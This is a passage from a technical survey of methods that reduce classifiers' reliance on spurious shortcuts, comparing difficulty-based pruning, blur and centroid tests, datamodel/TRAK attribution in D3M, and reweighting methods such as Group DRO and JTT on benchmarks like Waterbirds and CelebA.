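Deletion by core score does better than random deletion in eleven of the twelve comparisons and ties in the other, even though only random deletion uses true group labels. Mulchandani and Kim's main finding is that it matters which majority samples a practitioner deletes, not only how many, and these results are the best available support for extending that finding to strong shortcuts. The comparison is imperfect because the clustering makes mistakes, which leave the two sets with somewhat different numbers of samples from each group.

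On Waterbirds, the gain comes with lower average accuracy. At 40%, average accuracy is 92.6% with deletion by core score and 98.0% with random deletion. The images deleted by core score apparently helped the model recognize unusual birds on matching backgrounds, as we would expect from the long-tail argument. On Colored MNIST, however, average accuracy rose at all three sizes.

### Do the scores measure what they should?

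Researchers can check the scores directly on Waterbirds because they can separate the birds from the backgrounds again. Fazla and Hashemi trained separate models on birds alone and backgrounds alone, then compared each sample's average loss under those models with its core and spurious scores. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional. The spurious score had a similarity of 0.82 with the background-only loss and 0.57 with the bird-only loss. For the 100 images with the highest core scores, the core score had a similarity of 0.92 with the bird-only loss. Losses are never negative, so even unrelated lists have a positive cosine similarity. These values are therefore weaker evidence of a relationship than correlations of the same size, and the gap between 0.82 and 0.57 is more informative than either number alone.

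In plots by group, the spurious score, like EL2N, was higher for minority images, while the core score was similar across groups.

Another experiment replaced the clustering with true group labels. WGA rose by 0.2 points on Waterbirds, 0.9 on UrbanCars-B, 4.9 on Colored MNIST and 8.6 on MetaShift. Pruning kept 20% of MetaShift and 10% of the other datasets. We would expect the first model to have the most trouble finding minority samples in MetaShift, where the spurious correlation is weaker. However, the MetaShift results varied by more than four points between runs.

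### Settings and validation labels

Fazla and Hashemi used no group labels for training or validation. They took the networks, learning rates and other training settings from earlier studies, and did no tuning or early stopping. Earlier researchers may have used group-labeled validation data to choose some of those settings, so the method may still benefit indirectly from such labels.

Using 25 or 100 bins instead of 50 changed WGA by less than 1.5 points. Training the first model for slightly more or fewer epochs changed it by less than 2.5 points. Fazla and Hashemi report no similar test of the 0.4 threshold, which determines whether the algorithm deletes any hard majority samples.

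The share to keep matters more. On Waterbirds, WGA falls from 91.9% when the algorithm keeps 10% of the samples to 83.5% when it keeps 60%, because the additional samples all come from the majority. Keeping a share smaller than the minority's is also risky. MetaShift has 300 minority images among 1,800, so choosing true minority images first fills a 10% set entirely with them. This reverses the correlation, because every animal appears in the setting that is unusual for its class. That probably explains why selection with group labels reached only 70.1% on MetaShift when it kept 10%, compared with 80.8% when it kept 20%.

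A reasonable starting point is to keep a fraction of the data equal to twice the estimated minority share, which makes the two kinds of sample about equally common. The size of the high-loss cluster gives a rough estimate of the minority share, and a practitioner can check it by looking at some of the images.

### Finding minority samples by blurring images

Two other recent methods look for minority samples without using group labels, but neither deletes data. One uses the samples it finds to rebalance training, and the other uses them to correct the model's features.

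Kumar tests a network after it has fitted its training data. The idea is that the network classifies majority samples by a shared rule but memorizes the minority ones individually, and that memorized predictions are more fragile. The test compares the predicted class for each image x with the prediction for a blurred version T(x):

s(x) = 1 if the predicted class changes, otherwise 0

On Waterbirds, Kumar used a Gaussian blur with a kernel 21 pixels wide, about a tenth of the image width. It removes fine detail and preserves coarse shapes and colors. These are the shares of each training group whose prediction changed:

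| Group | Images | Prediction changed |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 7.3% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 70.7% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 69.6% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 3.5% |

The blur test flags 462 images. These include 169 minority images, or 70% of the minority, but the other 293 belong to the majority. Kumar divides each class into flagged and unflagged images, then retrains from the same starting weights with a sampler that draws equally often from the four resulting sets. WGA rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, about four fifths of the gain achieved when the sampler used true group labels, which brought WGA to 85.8%.

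These errors would matter more for pruning than for rebalancing. In rebalancing, a flagged majority image only appears too often, and an unflagged minority image still appears sometimes. If a practitioner used the flags to decide which samples to protect from pruning, about 17 of the 56 waterbirds on land would be unprotected. Deleting the flagged images as "fragile" would be worse, since it would remove 70% of the minority.

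The test may work for a simpler reason than memorization. Blurring destroys much of the bird but leaves the general color of a lake or forest, so a network that also uses the background may then rely on it. If so, the test might fail when the shortcut is a fine detail, such as a thin line or a pair of eyeglasses, because blurring would remove the shortcut and could change the predictions for majority samples instead. Kumar's single run used only one blur size, so it isn't enough to determine whether this explanation is right.

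### Finding minority samples by distance

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, look at where samples lie in a trained network's feature space, the list of numbers the network computes for each input before its final layer. They compute the average feature vector of each class, called its centroid. A strong spurious feature pulls minority samples away from their own class, so a waterbird in a forest may be closer to the landbird centroid than to the waterbird one. The method measures

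d(x) = ‖x − C_own‖² − ‖x − C_other‖²

where x is the sample's feature vector, C_own is its own class's centroid and C_other is the nearest centroid of another class. It treats a sample with a positive d as a minority sample.

A simplified model shows when this works. Let the label y and the spurious attribute a each be +1 or −1, with a = y in a share ρ of the samples. The core feature has the value y, the spurious feature has the value Ba, and the rest is noise. The centroid of class y is then ((2ρ − 1)By, y), and working out the distances gives

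d(x) = −4[1 + (2ρ − 1)B²ay]

For majority samples ay = 1, so d is always negative. For minority samples ay = −1, so d is positive only when (2ρ − 1)B² > 1. This is the condition Fazla and Hashemi derived for learning the spurious feature first, with B² as the spurious strength and 1 as the core strength. In these simplified models, learning speed and distance to the centroid stop distinguishing minority samples at exactly the same threshold, so someone who cannot find those samples with one method should not expect to find them with the other. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not suit weaker biases.

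After finding the two sets of samples in each class, the method averages each set and takes the midpoint of the two averages. This gives both sets equal weight, so the spurious parts cancel in the simplified model. The method then learns a transformation that rescales and shifts each feature separately to bring samples close to their class's midpoint. In theory, this shrinks spurious features to a constant and leaves core features unchanged. Finally, the method trains a new classifier on the transformed features, with equal numbers from the two sets. It drops any minority candidate that is still closer to the wrong class after the transformation, which may also exclude some mislabeled samples.

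On Waterbirds, this correction raised WGA from 72.6% to 91.1%, averaged over ten runs. WGA also rose from 68.1% to 73.1% on MultiNLI and from 31.2% to 70.2% on CheXpert, a chest X-ray dataset where the original network had focused on medical devices. The correction takes seconds once the network is trained. On Waterbirds, the transformation alone reached 87.9% and balanced sampling alone 86.9%, so combining them helps, but by less than the sum of their separate gains.

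The method uses no group labels, but it learns the transformation from validation data. Sagawa and colleagues split the Waterbirds validation and test sets evenly between the backgrounds, so the validation set has a far larger share of minority images than the training set. The gain may be smaller when the validation data has the same skew as the training data.

### Why the advice about hard samples differs

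The pruning methods treat the same four waterbirds differently when the shortcut is strong:

| Image | Hardest first by plain EL2N | With group labels | Fazla and Hashemi, keeping 40% or more | Fazla and Hashemi, keeping less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear bird on a lake | Kept | Kept | Kept | Random draw |
| Half-hidden bird on a lake | Usually kept | Deleted | Deleted | Random draw |
| Clear bird in a forest | Deleted | Kept | Kept | Kept |
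| Half-hidden bird in a forest | Deleted | Kept | Kept | Kept |

The two methods built for strong shortcuts delete the half-hidden bird on a lake when enough data remains, while pruning by plain EL2N usually keeps it. Deleting the hardest samples makes sense only when a sample's difficulty reflects the difficulty of its core feature, as it does for weak shortcuts such as eyeglasses.

The two-model method could also backfire on a weak shortcut. The first model would probably learn whatever makes most faces easy to classify, and the high-loss cluster would fill with faces that are hard to classify. The algorithm would keep those faces first, including the images of men with eyeglasses that teach the shortcut. This is a prediction, because Fazla and Hashemi report no test on a weak shortcut.

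All the methods that protect minority samples also protect some wrong labels. A landbird in a forest mislabeled "waterbird" ends up in the same group as real waterbirds on land, whether the groups come from clustering or from group labels. Pruning the majority gives such errors more influence on the retrained model. Checking all 56 images in the waterbird-on-land group by hand takes about five minutes.

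## Choosing samples by their measured effect on the failing group

Difficulty is only an indirect measure of the harm a training sample does, and how well that measure works depends on the strength of the shortcut. A more direct approach is to estimate how each sample changes the model's output on the failing group, then delete the samples that make that output worse. This requires labeled examples of the failing group, such as women with eyeglasses, but only in a validation set, which can be much smaller than the training set.

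### From retraining to a linear estimate

Data attribution gives every training sample a score for its effect on the model's output for one test sample. Ideally, a researcher would train the model with and without training sample i and take the difference:

τ(z)ᵢ = f(z; θ(S)) − f(z; θ(S without i))

Here S is the training set, θ(S) are the weights learned from it, and f(z; θ) is the model's output for test sample z. The output is often the margin, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the model's probability for the correct class. A negative score means the model does better on z without sample i.

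Doing this for every image in Waterbirds would take 4,795 extra training runs. One run per image would not be enough, because two networks trained on the same data with different random seeds give different outputs, and this difference can easily hide the effect of a single image.

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, trained networks on many random subsets of the data instead. They recorded each network's margin on z and fitted a linear regression that predicts the margin from the list of samples in the subset:

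predicted margin = τ₀ + the sum of τᵢ over all samples i in the subset

The fitted coefficients τᵢ are the attribution scores, and the regression as a whole is a datamodel. A penalty on large coefficients sets many of them to zero, because a prediction usually depends on only part of the training set. The same networks can be used for every test sample.

For CIFAR-10, they trained 300,000 small networks on random halves of the training set, which takes about a week on a machine with eight GPUs. On new random halves, the correlation between predicted and actual margins was above 0.99. For half of the test images, removing fewer than 200 training images (0.4% of the set) chosen using the scores was enough to make the model's answer wrong.

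### TRAK, a cheaper approximation

Few practitioners can train 300,000 networks. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, approximate the scores with far fewer:

1. Train a network and compute, for each sample, the gradient of the margin with respect to the weights. Near the trained weights, the network behaves approximately like a linear model with these gradients as its inputs.
2. Multiply each gradient by a random matrix. This shrinks it from millions of numbers to a manageable length and roughly preserves the similarities between gradients.
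3. Apply a formula that statisticians use to estimate the effect of removing one sample from a logistic regression.
4. Repeat with other networks, each trained on a random subset of the data, and average the results.
5. Set small scores to zero.

For a single network, the score is

τ(z)ᵢ = g(z)ᵀ (Σⱼ g(zⱼ) g(zⱼ)ᵀ)⁻¹ g(zᵢ) · (1 − pᵢ)

where g is the shortened gradient and pᵢ is the probability that the network gives the correct class of training sample i. The part before the dot measures whether a weight change that improves the model on sample i also improves it on z. It can be positive or negative. The factor 1 − pᵢ is the model's remaining error on sample i, which for two classes is the EL2N score divided by √2. TRAK therefore multiplies a kind of difficulty score by a term that shows whether the sample helps or hurts z.

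To test the scores, Park and colleagues retrained networks on 100 random halves of the data and compared the networks' outputs with those the scores predicted. The rank correlation between the two is called the linear datamodeling score (LDS). TRAK scored close to datamodels with, on average, less than a hundredth of the computation. Influence functions, the older approximation that Yang and colleagues had tried without success, scored much worse on neural networks.

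### How D3M chooses samples to delete

Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, use these scores to prune. The method needs group labels for the validation set but none for the training set:

1. Train a model with ERM and measure its average loss ℓ_g on each validation group g.
2. Compute the TRAK score of every training sample for every validation sample.
3. Average the scores within each validation group. The result, τ(g)ᵢ, is the effect of training sample i on group g.
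4. Combine these averages into one group alignment score per training sample, giving more weight to groups with a high loss.
5. Delete every sample with a negative group alignment score and retrain on the rest.

The group alignment score is

Aᵢ = Σ_g exp(β ℓ_g) τ(g)ᵢ / Σ_g exp(β ℓ_g)

The setting β controls how much more the worst groups count. At zero, all groups count equally. At very large values, only the worst group counts, which is a poor choice if the model fails on several. Jain and colleagues set β to 1 and do not tune it. This weighting is mild, giving two groups with losses of 0.2 and 0.9 weights of 33% and 67%.

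A practitioner can also choose the number of deletions by trying several values and comparing WGA on the validation set. Jain and colleagues found that deleting every sample with a negative score removes slightly too many, but used this rule for their main results because it avoids the search.

### A worked example

Suppose a training set consists of four images of waterbirds, and the model uses only two features. The core feature x_c is 1 if the bird is clearly visible and 0 if it is hidden. The spurious feature x_s is 1 if the background is a lake and −1 if it is a forest. The model has learned a weight of 1 for the bird and 1.5 for the background, so its margin for "waterbird" is x_c + 1.5 x_s.

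The gradient of this margin is (x_c, x_s). Adding up the outer products of each of the four gradients with itself gives a matrix with 2 and 4 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The first part of the TRAK score for a test image and a training image is therefore half the product of their core features plus a quarter of the product of their spurious features.

The validation set has one clear bird on a lake, with a loss of 0.08, and one clear bird in a forest, with a loss of 0.97. With β = 1, their weights are 0.29 and 0.71.

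| Training image | Probability of "waterbird" | EL2N | Effect on lake group | Effect on forest group | Group alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear bird on a lake | 0.92 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Hidden bird on a lake | 0.82 | 0.26 | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.02 |
| Clear bird in a forest | 0.38 | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Hidden bird in a forest | 0.18 | 1.16 | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.09 |

For the hidden bird on a lake, the first part of the score is 0.25 for the lake group and −0.25 for the forest group. Multiplying by the remaining error of 0.18 gives effects of 0.05 and −0.05, and the weighted average is 0.29 × 0.05 − 0.71 × 0.05 ≈ −0.02. This is the only negative score, so D3M deletes only this image. Pruning the hardest images by EL2N would instead start by removing the two birds in forests. If both groups had equal weight, the hidden bird on a lake would score exactly zero and stay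 in the training set.

### Results

Jain and colleagues tested D3M on Waterbirds, MultiNLI and two CelebA tasks. CelebA-Blond is the usual hair-color task. In CelebA-Age, the model classifies people as young or old, and the training data has too many young women and old men. These are the worst-group accuracies (%):

| Method | Group labels used | CelebA-Age | CelebA-Blond | Waterbirds | MultiNLI |
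|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 56.7 | 45.9 | 57.9 | 67.2 |
| Auto-D3M | None | 76.0 | 83.8 | 81.0 | 75.0 |
| JTT | Validation | 61.0 | 81.6 | 63.6 | 72.6 |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation | 70.4 | 88.4 | 89.0 | 74.7 |
| D3M | Validation | 75.6 | 90.0 | 87.2 | 76.0 |
| Balanced sampling | Training and validation | 75.6 | 88.4 | 81.2 | 68.4 |
| Deletion to equal group sizes | Training and validation | 68.5 | 88.3 | 85.5 | 67.8 |
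| Group DRO (minimizes the worst group's loss) | Training and validation | 74.8 | 90.6 | 72.5 | 77.7 |

Among the methods that use only validation group labels, D3M is best on every dataset except Waterbirds. Last-layer retraining has an advantage there because it fits the model directly to the validation set, which contains 133 waterbirds on land compared with 56 in the training set. The table gives no spread across runs, so gaps of one or two points mean little.

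The CelebA-Age result is the clearest evidence that D3M's choice of samples matters. The training set has 40,000 majority and 10,000 minority images, so balancing the groups by deletion removes 30,000. D3M needed to remove only about 10,000. (The paper's introduction gives a figure 2.4 times smaller than balancing, or 12,500, which may be the count under the negative-score rule.) Even if all 10,000 came from the majority, the majority would still outnumber the minority three to one. Better balance therefore cannot fully explain this result, though it could explain Mulchandani and Kim's result on Waterbirds.

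Jain and colleagues also compared D3M with random deletion and with random deletion from the majority groups, plotting WGA against the number of images removed. They report that D3M raised WGA more efficiently than either. Keeping more data probably helps too. On CelebA-Age, the average of the group accuracies was 81.1% for D3M, 78.0% for ERM and 77.6% for deleting images until the groups were equal in size.

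Zhou, Liu and Jiang (2025) found a smaller gain when they used D3M as a baseline for their own method in *FairNet*. D3M raised WGA from 77.9% with ERM to 82.0% on CelebA, and from 67.3% to 72.8% on MultiNLI, while overall accuracy fell by 0.6 and 1.6 points respectively. The CelebA figures are not comparable with those above because they used a different network and their task was to predict gender, with blond hair as the sensitive attribute. Researchers also have less reason to tune a baseline than their own method.

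### What D3M removes

Jain and colleagues used CelebA's many other attribute labels to describe the images with negative scores. Images of young people with gray or blond hair and of old people with stubble, bushy eyebrows or sideburns had the lowest average scores. Removing all the images in these five categories and retraining raised WGA from 56.7% to 68.4%, about three fifths of the gain from D3M.

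These categories partly match the profile of a majority sample whose core feature is hard to recognize. Old people with stubble or sideburns are nearly all men, so they belong to a majority group. A young person with gray hair is hard to recognize as young. But stubble is an unusually clear sign of gender, so images with it may score badly because their spurious feature is strong, even if the person's age is easy to see. Young people with blond hair are not obviously hard to classify. Difficulty scores for the removed images would help separate these explanations, but Jain and colleagues don't report them.

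*Improving Subgroup Robustness via Data Selection*, the conference version of the paper, reports that many of the images in these categories had wrong labels, such as platinum blond hair labeled as gray. Errors in hair color do not affect training, because the model learns only the age labels. Wrong age labels would matter more, and part of D3M's gain could come from removing them. D3M has no rule protecting minority samples, so it can delete a mislabeled one that the methods for strong shortcuts would keep.

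Whether attribution and difficulty select the same samples seems to be an open question. Jain and colleagues compared D3M with random deletion and balancing but not with a difficulty score. Both lines of work report results on MultiNLI and Waterbirds, but these do not settle the question. On MultiNLI, D3M and Mulchandani and Kim's method for strong shortcuts both reached a WGA of about 76%, although D3M used no group labels for the training data. On Waterbirds, the ERM baselines differ by 17 points, and D3M used a smaller network, a ResNet-18. A useful comparison would be to train the same network on the same data, delete the same number of samples by each score, and report how many samples the two selections share.

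In principle, attribution does not require deciding whether a shortcut is weak or strong, because the sign of the score separates a hidden bird on a lake from one in a forest. It is too early to rely on this for weak shortcuts, because the four main benchmarks all have strong correlations and do not include the eyeglasses task.

### Auto-D3M: inferring the groups

Auto-D3M replaces the validation group labels with groups that it infers from the attribution scores. Jain and colleagues expect a failing group to depend on different training samples from the rest of its class. Waterbirds on lakes, for example, should depend mostly on lake images. For each class, the method works as follows:

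1. Put the TRAK scores in a table, with a row for each validation sample and a column for each training sample.
2. Find the table's first principal component, the direction in which the rows differ most.
3. Measure how far each row lies along this direction and split the samples at a threshold.
4. Treat the two sides as groups and run D3M.

With these inferred groups, WGA was within about one point of D3M's on CelebA-Age and MultiNLI and about six points lower on the other two datasets. On MultiNLI, however, Jain and colleagues looked at the components and chose one that separated examples with and without negation, which required them to suspect negation already.

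They set the threshold so that the group with lower accuracy contains 35% of the class's validation samples. This suits Waterbirds, where half of each class in the validation set contradicts the shortcut. If only 5% did, at least six sevenths of the inferred group would be majority samples, and the scores of those samples would dominate the group average.

No method can guarantee success without group labels, because any model that makes mistakes has a worst-group accuracy of zero if its errors count as a group. Auto-D3M works only if the group that matters to the user also stands out in the attribution scores.

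To try it on biases that nobody had planted, Jain and colleagues applied it to ImageNet. The first component separated photographs of tench (a fish) with and without people, and cooked from raw cauliflower. They also ran D3M after assigning the groups by hand. These are the worst-group accuracies (%) for four classes:

| Class (bias) | ERM | Auto-D3M | D3M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red wolf (red coat) | 22.6 | 39.3 | 52.4 |
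| Tench (person present) | 78.1 | 80.0 | 86.9 |
| Cauliflower (not cooked) | 63.6 | 79.4 | 79.6 |
| Strawberry (not on a plate) | 35.6 | 50.5 | 51.9 |

Accuracy over all of ImageNet changed by less than 0.3 points. Each class has only 50 test images, so the group figures are imprecise. For a group of 25 images, an accuracy of 50% has a standard error of ten points. The negative-score rule removed too many images here, so Jain and colleagues used held-out data to search for the best number to remove.

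### Costs and interactions between samples

D3M takes far more computation than pruning by difficulty. Jain and colleagues compute TRAK scores from 100 models, each trained on half the data, which takes about as much computation as 50 ordinary training runs. They must also compute a gradient for every training and validation sample in every model. Park and colleagues suggest reducing the computation by using several checkpoints from one training run instead of separate models.

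A more basic limitation is that D3M adds up the effects of single samples. If 100 images teach the same shortcut, removing any one of them may change almost nothing, because the other 99 still teach it. Each image then looks nearly harmless, even though removing all 100 would make a large difference.

The linear model of Yang and colleagues shows how large the error can be. In the earlier example, the spurious feature raised the output by 0.24 with 1% carriers and by 0.35 with 10%. Each additional percentage point therefore added about 0.012 on average, and less near 10%. Summing the single-sample effects at 10% would predict that removing all the carriers lowers the output by at most 0.12. The true drop is 0.35, about three times as much.

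Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Most Influential Subset Selection* that selecting the samples with the highest individual influence can miss the most influential set, even in linear regression. Deleting a few samples, recomputing the scores and repeating partly solves the problem, but for D3M each round would require training many models again. They also question measures such as the LDS, which assume that a group's effect is the sum of its samples' individual effects.

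*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) reports a practical failure of the same kind. The researchers used individual influence scores to choose which of 5,000 images of digits or clothing to keep, then retrained a small network. The chosen subsets did worse than random ones because they left out entire classes. D3M is less likely to fail this way, since it deletes only a minority of the samples and its score includes every group, but the class counts are still worth checking before retraining because the check takes almost no time.

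### Newer attribution methods

Recent work also uses attribution against bias in other ways. *IFFair* (2025) uses influence functions to reweight samples rather than delete them. *Text‑Guided Data Attribution*, a workshop paper, aims to trace reliance on simple spurious features back to the training data.

Differentiating through the whole training run may give more accurate scores. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes how a tiny change in the weight of each training sample would affect the final model's output. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) describes its predictions of the effect of removing data as nearly perfect. MAGIC needs more compute as the number of test samples grows, while TRAK's compute stays roughly constant, and the 2026 paper tries to handle many test samples at once. D3M might not need this improvement, because its score is the effect of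 a training sample on one number, the weighted average margin over the validation groups. A single MAGIC computation should therefore be enough. Auto-D3M, however, needs separate scores for each validation sample.

Long training runs are still a problem. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) checked MAGIC's scores by retraining and found LDS values between 0.57 and 0.99 over short stretches of training. Over a full run, the values were only 0.22 and 0.17 for two random seeds. With 12 subsets tested, neither value is distinguishable from no correlation. The gradient grew by 0.4 to 0.5% at every step, which multiplies it by about 90 over 1,000 steps.

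*Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) warns against treating influence estimates as definitive evidence about individual samples. Before deleting any samples, a practitioner can test the scores by removing random subsets, retraining, and checking how well the predicted margins on the failing group correlate with the actual ones. With 12 subsets, the correlation has a standard error of about 0.3, so the test can detect only a very strong relationship. Using 100 subsets, as Park and colleagues did, reduces the error to about 0.1 but requires at least 100 additional training runs.

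## How pruning compares with reweighting and group-robust training

Most methods for reducing reliance on shortcuts keep the whole training set and either change how much each sample counts or retrain part of the network on better-balanced data. Their need for group labels limits who can use them. Some require a label for every training sample, while others use labels only in a smaller validation set, usually to choose settings.

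### Methods that need group labels for training

Importance weighting multiplies each sample's loss by a weight that depends on its group g:

(1/n) Σᵢ w_g ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

The usual weight is one divided by the group's share of the training set. In Waterbirds, this is 85.6 for a waterbird on land and 1.4 for a landbird on land, so all four groups contribute equally. Drawing equally often from each group has the same effect on average, and training takes about as long as with ERM. When Sagawa and colleagues tested this kind of sampling, WGA rose from 63.7% to 88.0% on Waterbirds but fell from 66.4% to 64.8% on MultiNLI. They suspect that it emphasized the rarest group too much, to the detriment of the others.

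Group-balanced subsampling randomly deletes samples until every group is the size of the smallest, then trains with ERM. This leaves 224 images in Waterbirds and 9,126 examples in MultiNLI, less than 5% of each dataset. It is a form of data pruning that ignores how difficult each sample is. Idrissi and colleagues, in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, found that it trains about seven times faster than Group DRO.

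Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO) minimizes the average loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

min over θ of max over g of (1/n_g) Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here the sum covers the n_g samples in group g. Switching abruptly from one worst group to another makes training unstable, so the algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues keeps a weight q_g for each group. At each step, it draws a sample from some group g and makes two updates:

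1. Multiply q_g by exp(η ℓ), where ℓ is the loss on that sample and η is a step size, then rescale all the weights to add up to 1.
2. Take an ordinary gradient step on that sample, multiplied by q_g.

If four groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.05, 0.05, 0.5 and 2.0, then after ten updates per group with η = 0.1 and no change in the losses, the worst group's weight rises from 25% to 66%. Once its loss falls below that of the other groups, its share shrinks again. Importance weighting uses fixed weights that don't respond to the losses. Sagawa and colleagues prove that fixed weights can reproduce the Group DRO solution when the loss is convex, but not always when it is non-convex, as in neural networks. In their counterexample with two samples, Group DRO reaches a worst loss of 0.6, while every choice of fixed weights ends at 1.0.

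Group DRO adds less than 5% to the running time, but it needs careful tuning. A network that fits its training data perfectly has almost no loss in any group, so Group DRO has no worst group to improve. With standard settings, it therefore reached the same WGA as ERM on the CelebA hair-color task, 41.1%. It reached 86.7% with a much stronger penalty on large weights and 88.3% with early stopping.

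Sagawa and colleagues also tried adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, because small groups lose more accuracy between training and testing. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. On Waterbirds, the adjustment raised WGA from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. Choosing C, the penalty and the stopping time requires group labels in the validation set as well.

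Progressive data expansion (PDE), from Deng and colleagues (2023), minimizes the ordinary average loss on a growing training set. It starts with a small group-balanced subset, so the network learns core features before it sees the skewed data, and then adds random samples from the rest of the data in stages. PDE needs group labels on the training data to build the first subset and on the validation data to choose its settings. It trains only one model, and its early epochs are short.

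### Methods that can work with validation labels alone

JTT infers which training samples need more weight. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, train a model with ERM for T epochs and collect the samples it misclassifies in an error set E. They then train a new model on

λ Σ (losses in E) + Σ (losses outside E)

where λ is greater than 1. Both T and λ matter. If T is too large, the first model fits everything and E is empty. Idrissi and colleagues searched over values of λ from 4 to 100. Choosing among them takes group labels in the validation set, and the procedure took 1.9 times as long as ERM in their tests. Over four datasets, Liu and colleagues report an average WGA 16.2 points above ERM, with average accuracy 4.2 points lower. JTT closed three quarters of the gap between ERM and Group DRO.

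Correct-n-Contrast (CnC), from Zhang and colleagues (2022), also begins with an ERM model but uses its predictions to compare samples. For each sample x, a positive is a sample of the same class for which the first model predicted a different class. A negative is a sample of another class for which it predicted the same class as for x. A waterbird on a lake would typically have a waterbird in a forest as a positive and a landbird on water as a negative. The second model minimizes a mixture of the usual classification loss and a contrastive loss, which for a positive x⁺ is

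−log [ exp(s(x, x⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(s(x, x′)/τ) ]

The function s measures the similarity of two feature vectors, τ is a scale, and the sum runs over the chosen positives and negatives. Minimizing this loss brings the two waterbirds' features together and pushes the landbird's away. Tuning CnC requires validation group labels. Its second training run takes longer than an ordinary one because each update compares several samples.

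Last-layer retraining, or deep feature reweighting (DFR), comes from Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson. It trains a network with ERM, freezes every layer except the last, and refits that layer on a group-balanced set B:

min over W of Σ ℓ(Wφ(x), y) + a penalty on W, summed over B

Here φ(x) is the frozen feature vector and W is the new last layer. One version takes B from the training data, which must then have group labels. The other takes B from held-out data, such as part of the validation set, and needs group labels only for those samples. Refitting one layer adds little time. The method can succeed only if the ERM network has already learned useful information about the core feature.

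### Why a small weight differs from deletion

In a linear model trained for long enough, giving a sample a weight of 0.01 can have a very different result from deleting it, even though the two seem almost the same.

Consider a classifier with two features. Each training image supplies some evidence for its correct label from the bird and some from the background, which is negative if the background suggests the wrong label:

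| Image | Bird | Background | Number of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear bird, matching background | 2 | 1 | 50 |
| Hidden bird, matching background | 0.5 | 1 | 45 |
| Clear bird, wrong background | 2 | −1 | 5 |

The classifier multiplies these values by a core weight w_c and a spurious weight w_s, then adds the results to get the image's margin. The prediction is correct when the margin is positive. The data are separable, meaning some choice of weights classifies every image correctly. Under the logistic loss, gradient descent therefore keeps enlarging the weights, because larger margins always reduce the loss a little more. The direction of the weights approaches the max-margin solution, which makes the smallest margin as large as possible for weights of a given length.

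That direction is (0.8, 0.6). It gives clear birds on matching backgrounds a margin of 2.2 and the other two kinds of image a margin of 1.0. Only the images at 1.0 determine the solution. The spurious weight is 0.75 times the core weight. The classifier misclassifies a hidden bird on the wrong background, because its margin is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.2.

Deleting the 45 hidden birds on matching backgrounds moves the solution to (1, 0), so the classifier ignores the background and recognizes the hidden bird on the wrong background. Deleting the 50 clear birds on matching backgrounds does not change the solution, because they are not on the margin. Deleting the five birds on wrong backgrounds raises the spurious weight to twice the core weight. When a shortcut is strong, pruning the hardest samples can therefore make the classifier rely on it more.

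Loss weights cannot move the solution in this way. For a large margin m, the logistic loss is close to e^(−m). Multiplying it by λ gives

λ e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln λ))

Giving a sample a weight of 19 has the same effect as reducing its margin by ln 19, or about 2.9. That reduction matters when margins are around 3 but matters little when they are around 300, and here the margins grow without limit. Deleting a sample is the exception, because it sets the weight to zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity.

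The next table gives the ratio of the spurious weight to the core weight at three stages of training. The weight of 19 on each of the five images with wrong backgrounds makes them count as much as the other 95 combined.

| Training data | After the first step from zero | When the weights reach a length of 10 | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images, equal weights | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Wrong backgrounds weighted 19 times | 0 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
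| Hidden birds on matching backgrounds deleted | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0 |

Reweighting the samples has its full effect at first, then loses it as training goes on and the model's weights grow. Early stopping and a strong penalty on large weights both limit that growth, which keeps the model near the left of the table, where reweighting still works. The effect fades slowly, because the weight vector takes roughly 150 times as many steps to reach a length of 10 as to reach a length of 5. Real training runs usually end well before the limit and keep part of the benefit.

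Idrissi and colleagues show the same effect in a more realistic linear example. They add 1,200 noise features, which a model can use to memorize individual samples. A model trained with ERM uses the spurious feature to classify the majority groups and memorizes the minority samples. With subsampling, the model learns the core feature. Group weighting also works at first, but its worst-group accuracy on test data declines as training continues, so the user has to stop training at the right time.

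Random subsampling would usually fail in the two-feature example if training ran to the limit. Five images drawn at random from the 95 with matching backgrounds include at least one hidden bird 96% of the time, and one is enough to keep the old solution. Real images vary much more, and the most extreme ones are rare. A large group contains more of them than a small group, so cutting the large group down removes most of them. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that cutting all groups to the same size can lower the worst-group error of a max-margin classifier when the data have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are fairly common.

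Neural networks also learn their features during training, so this doesn't prove that deletion is better for them. Idrissi and colleagues found little difference in accuracy between subsampling and group weighting when they used tuning and early stopping. Worst-group accuracy was 89.1% with subsampling and 87.6% with group weighting on Waterbirds, and 68.9% and 69.6% on MultiNLI, gaps that are within the variation between runs. In their tests, deletion had the practical advantage of training faster and depending less on stopping at the right time.

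### Mulchandani and Kim's comparison

Mulchandani and Kim compare their pruning method for strong shortcuts with ERM and five rivals. The figures are percentages:

| Method | Waterbirds WGA | Waterbirds mean | MultiNLI WGA | MultiNLI mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.81 | 98.10 | 65.9 | 82.8 |
| JTT | 86.7 | 93.3 | 72.6 | 78.6 |
| CnC | 88.5 | 90.9 | – | – |
| Group DRO | 86.0 | 93.2 | 77.7 | 81.4 |
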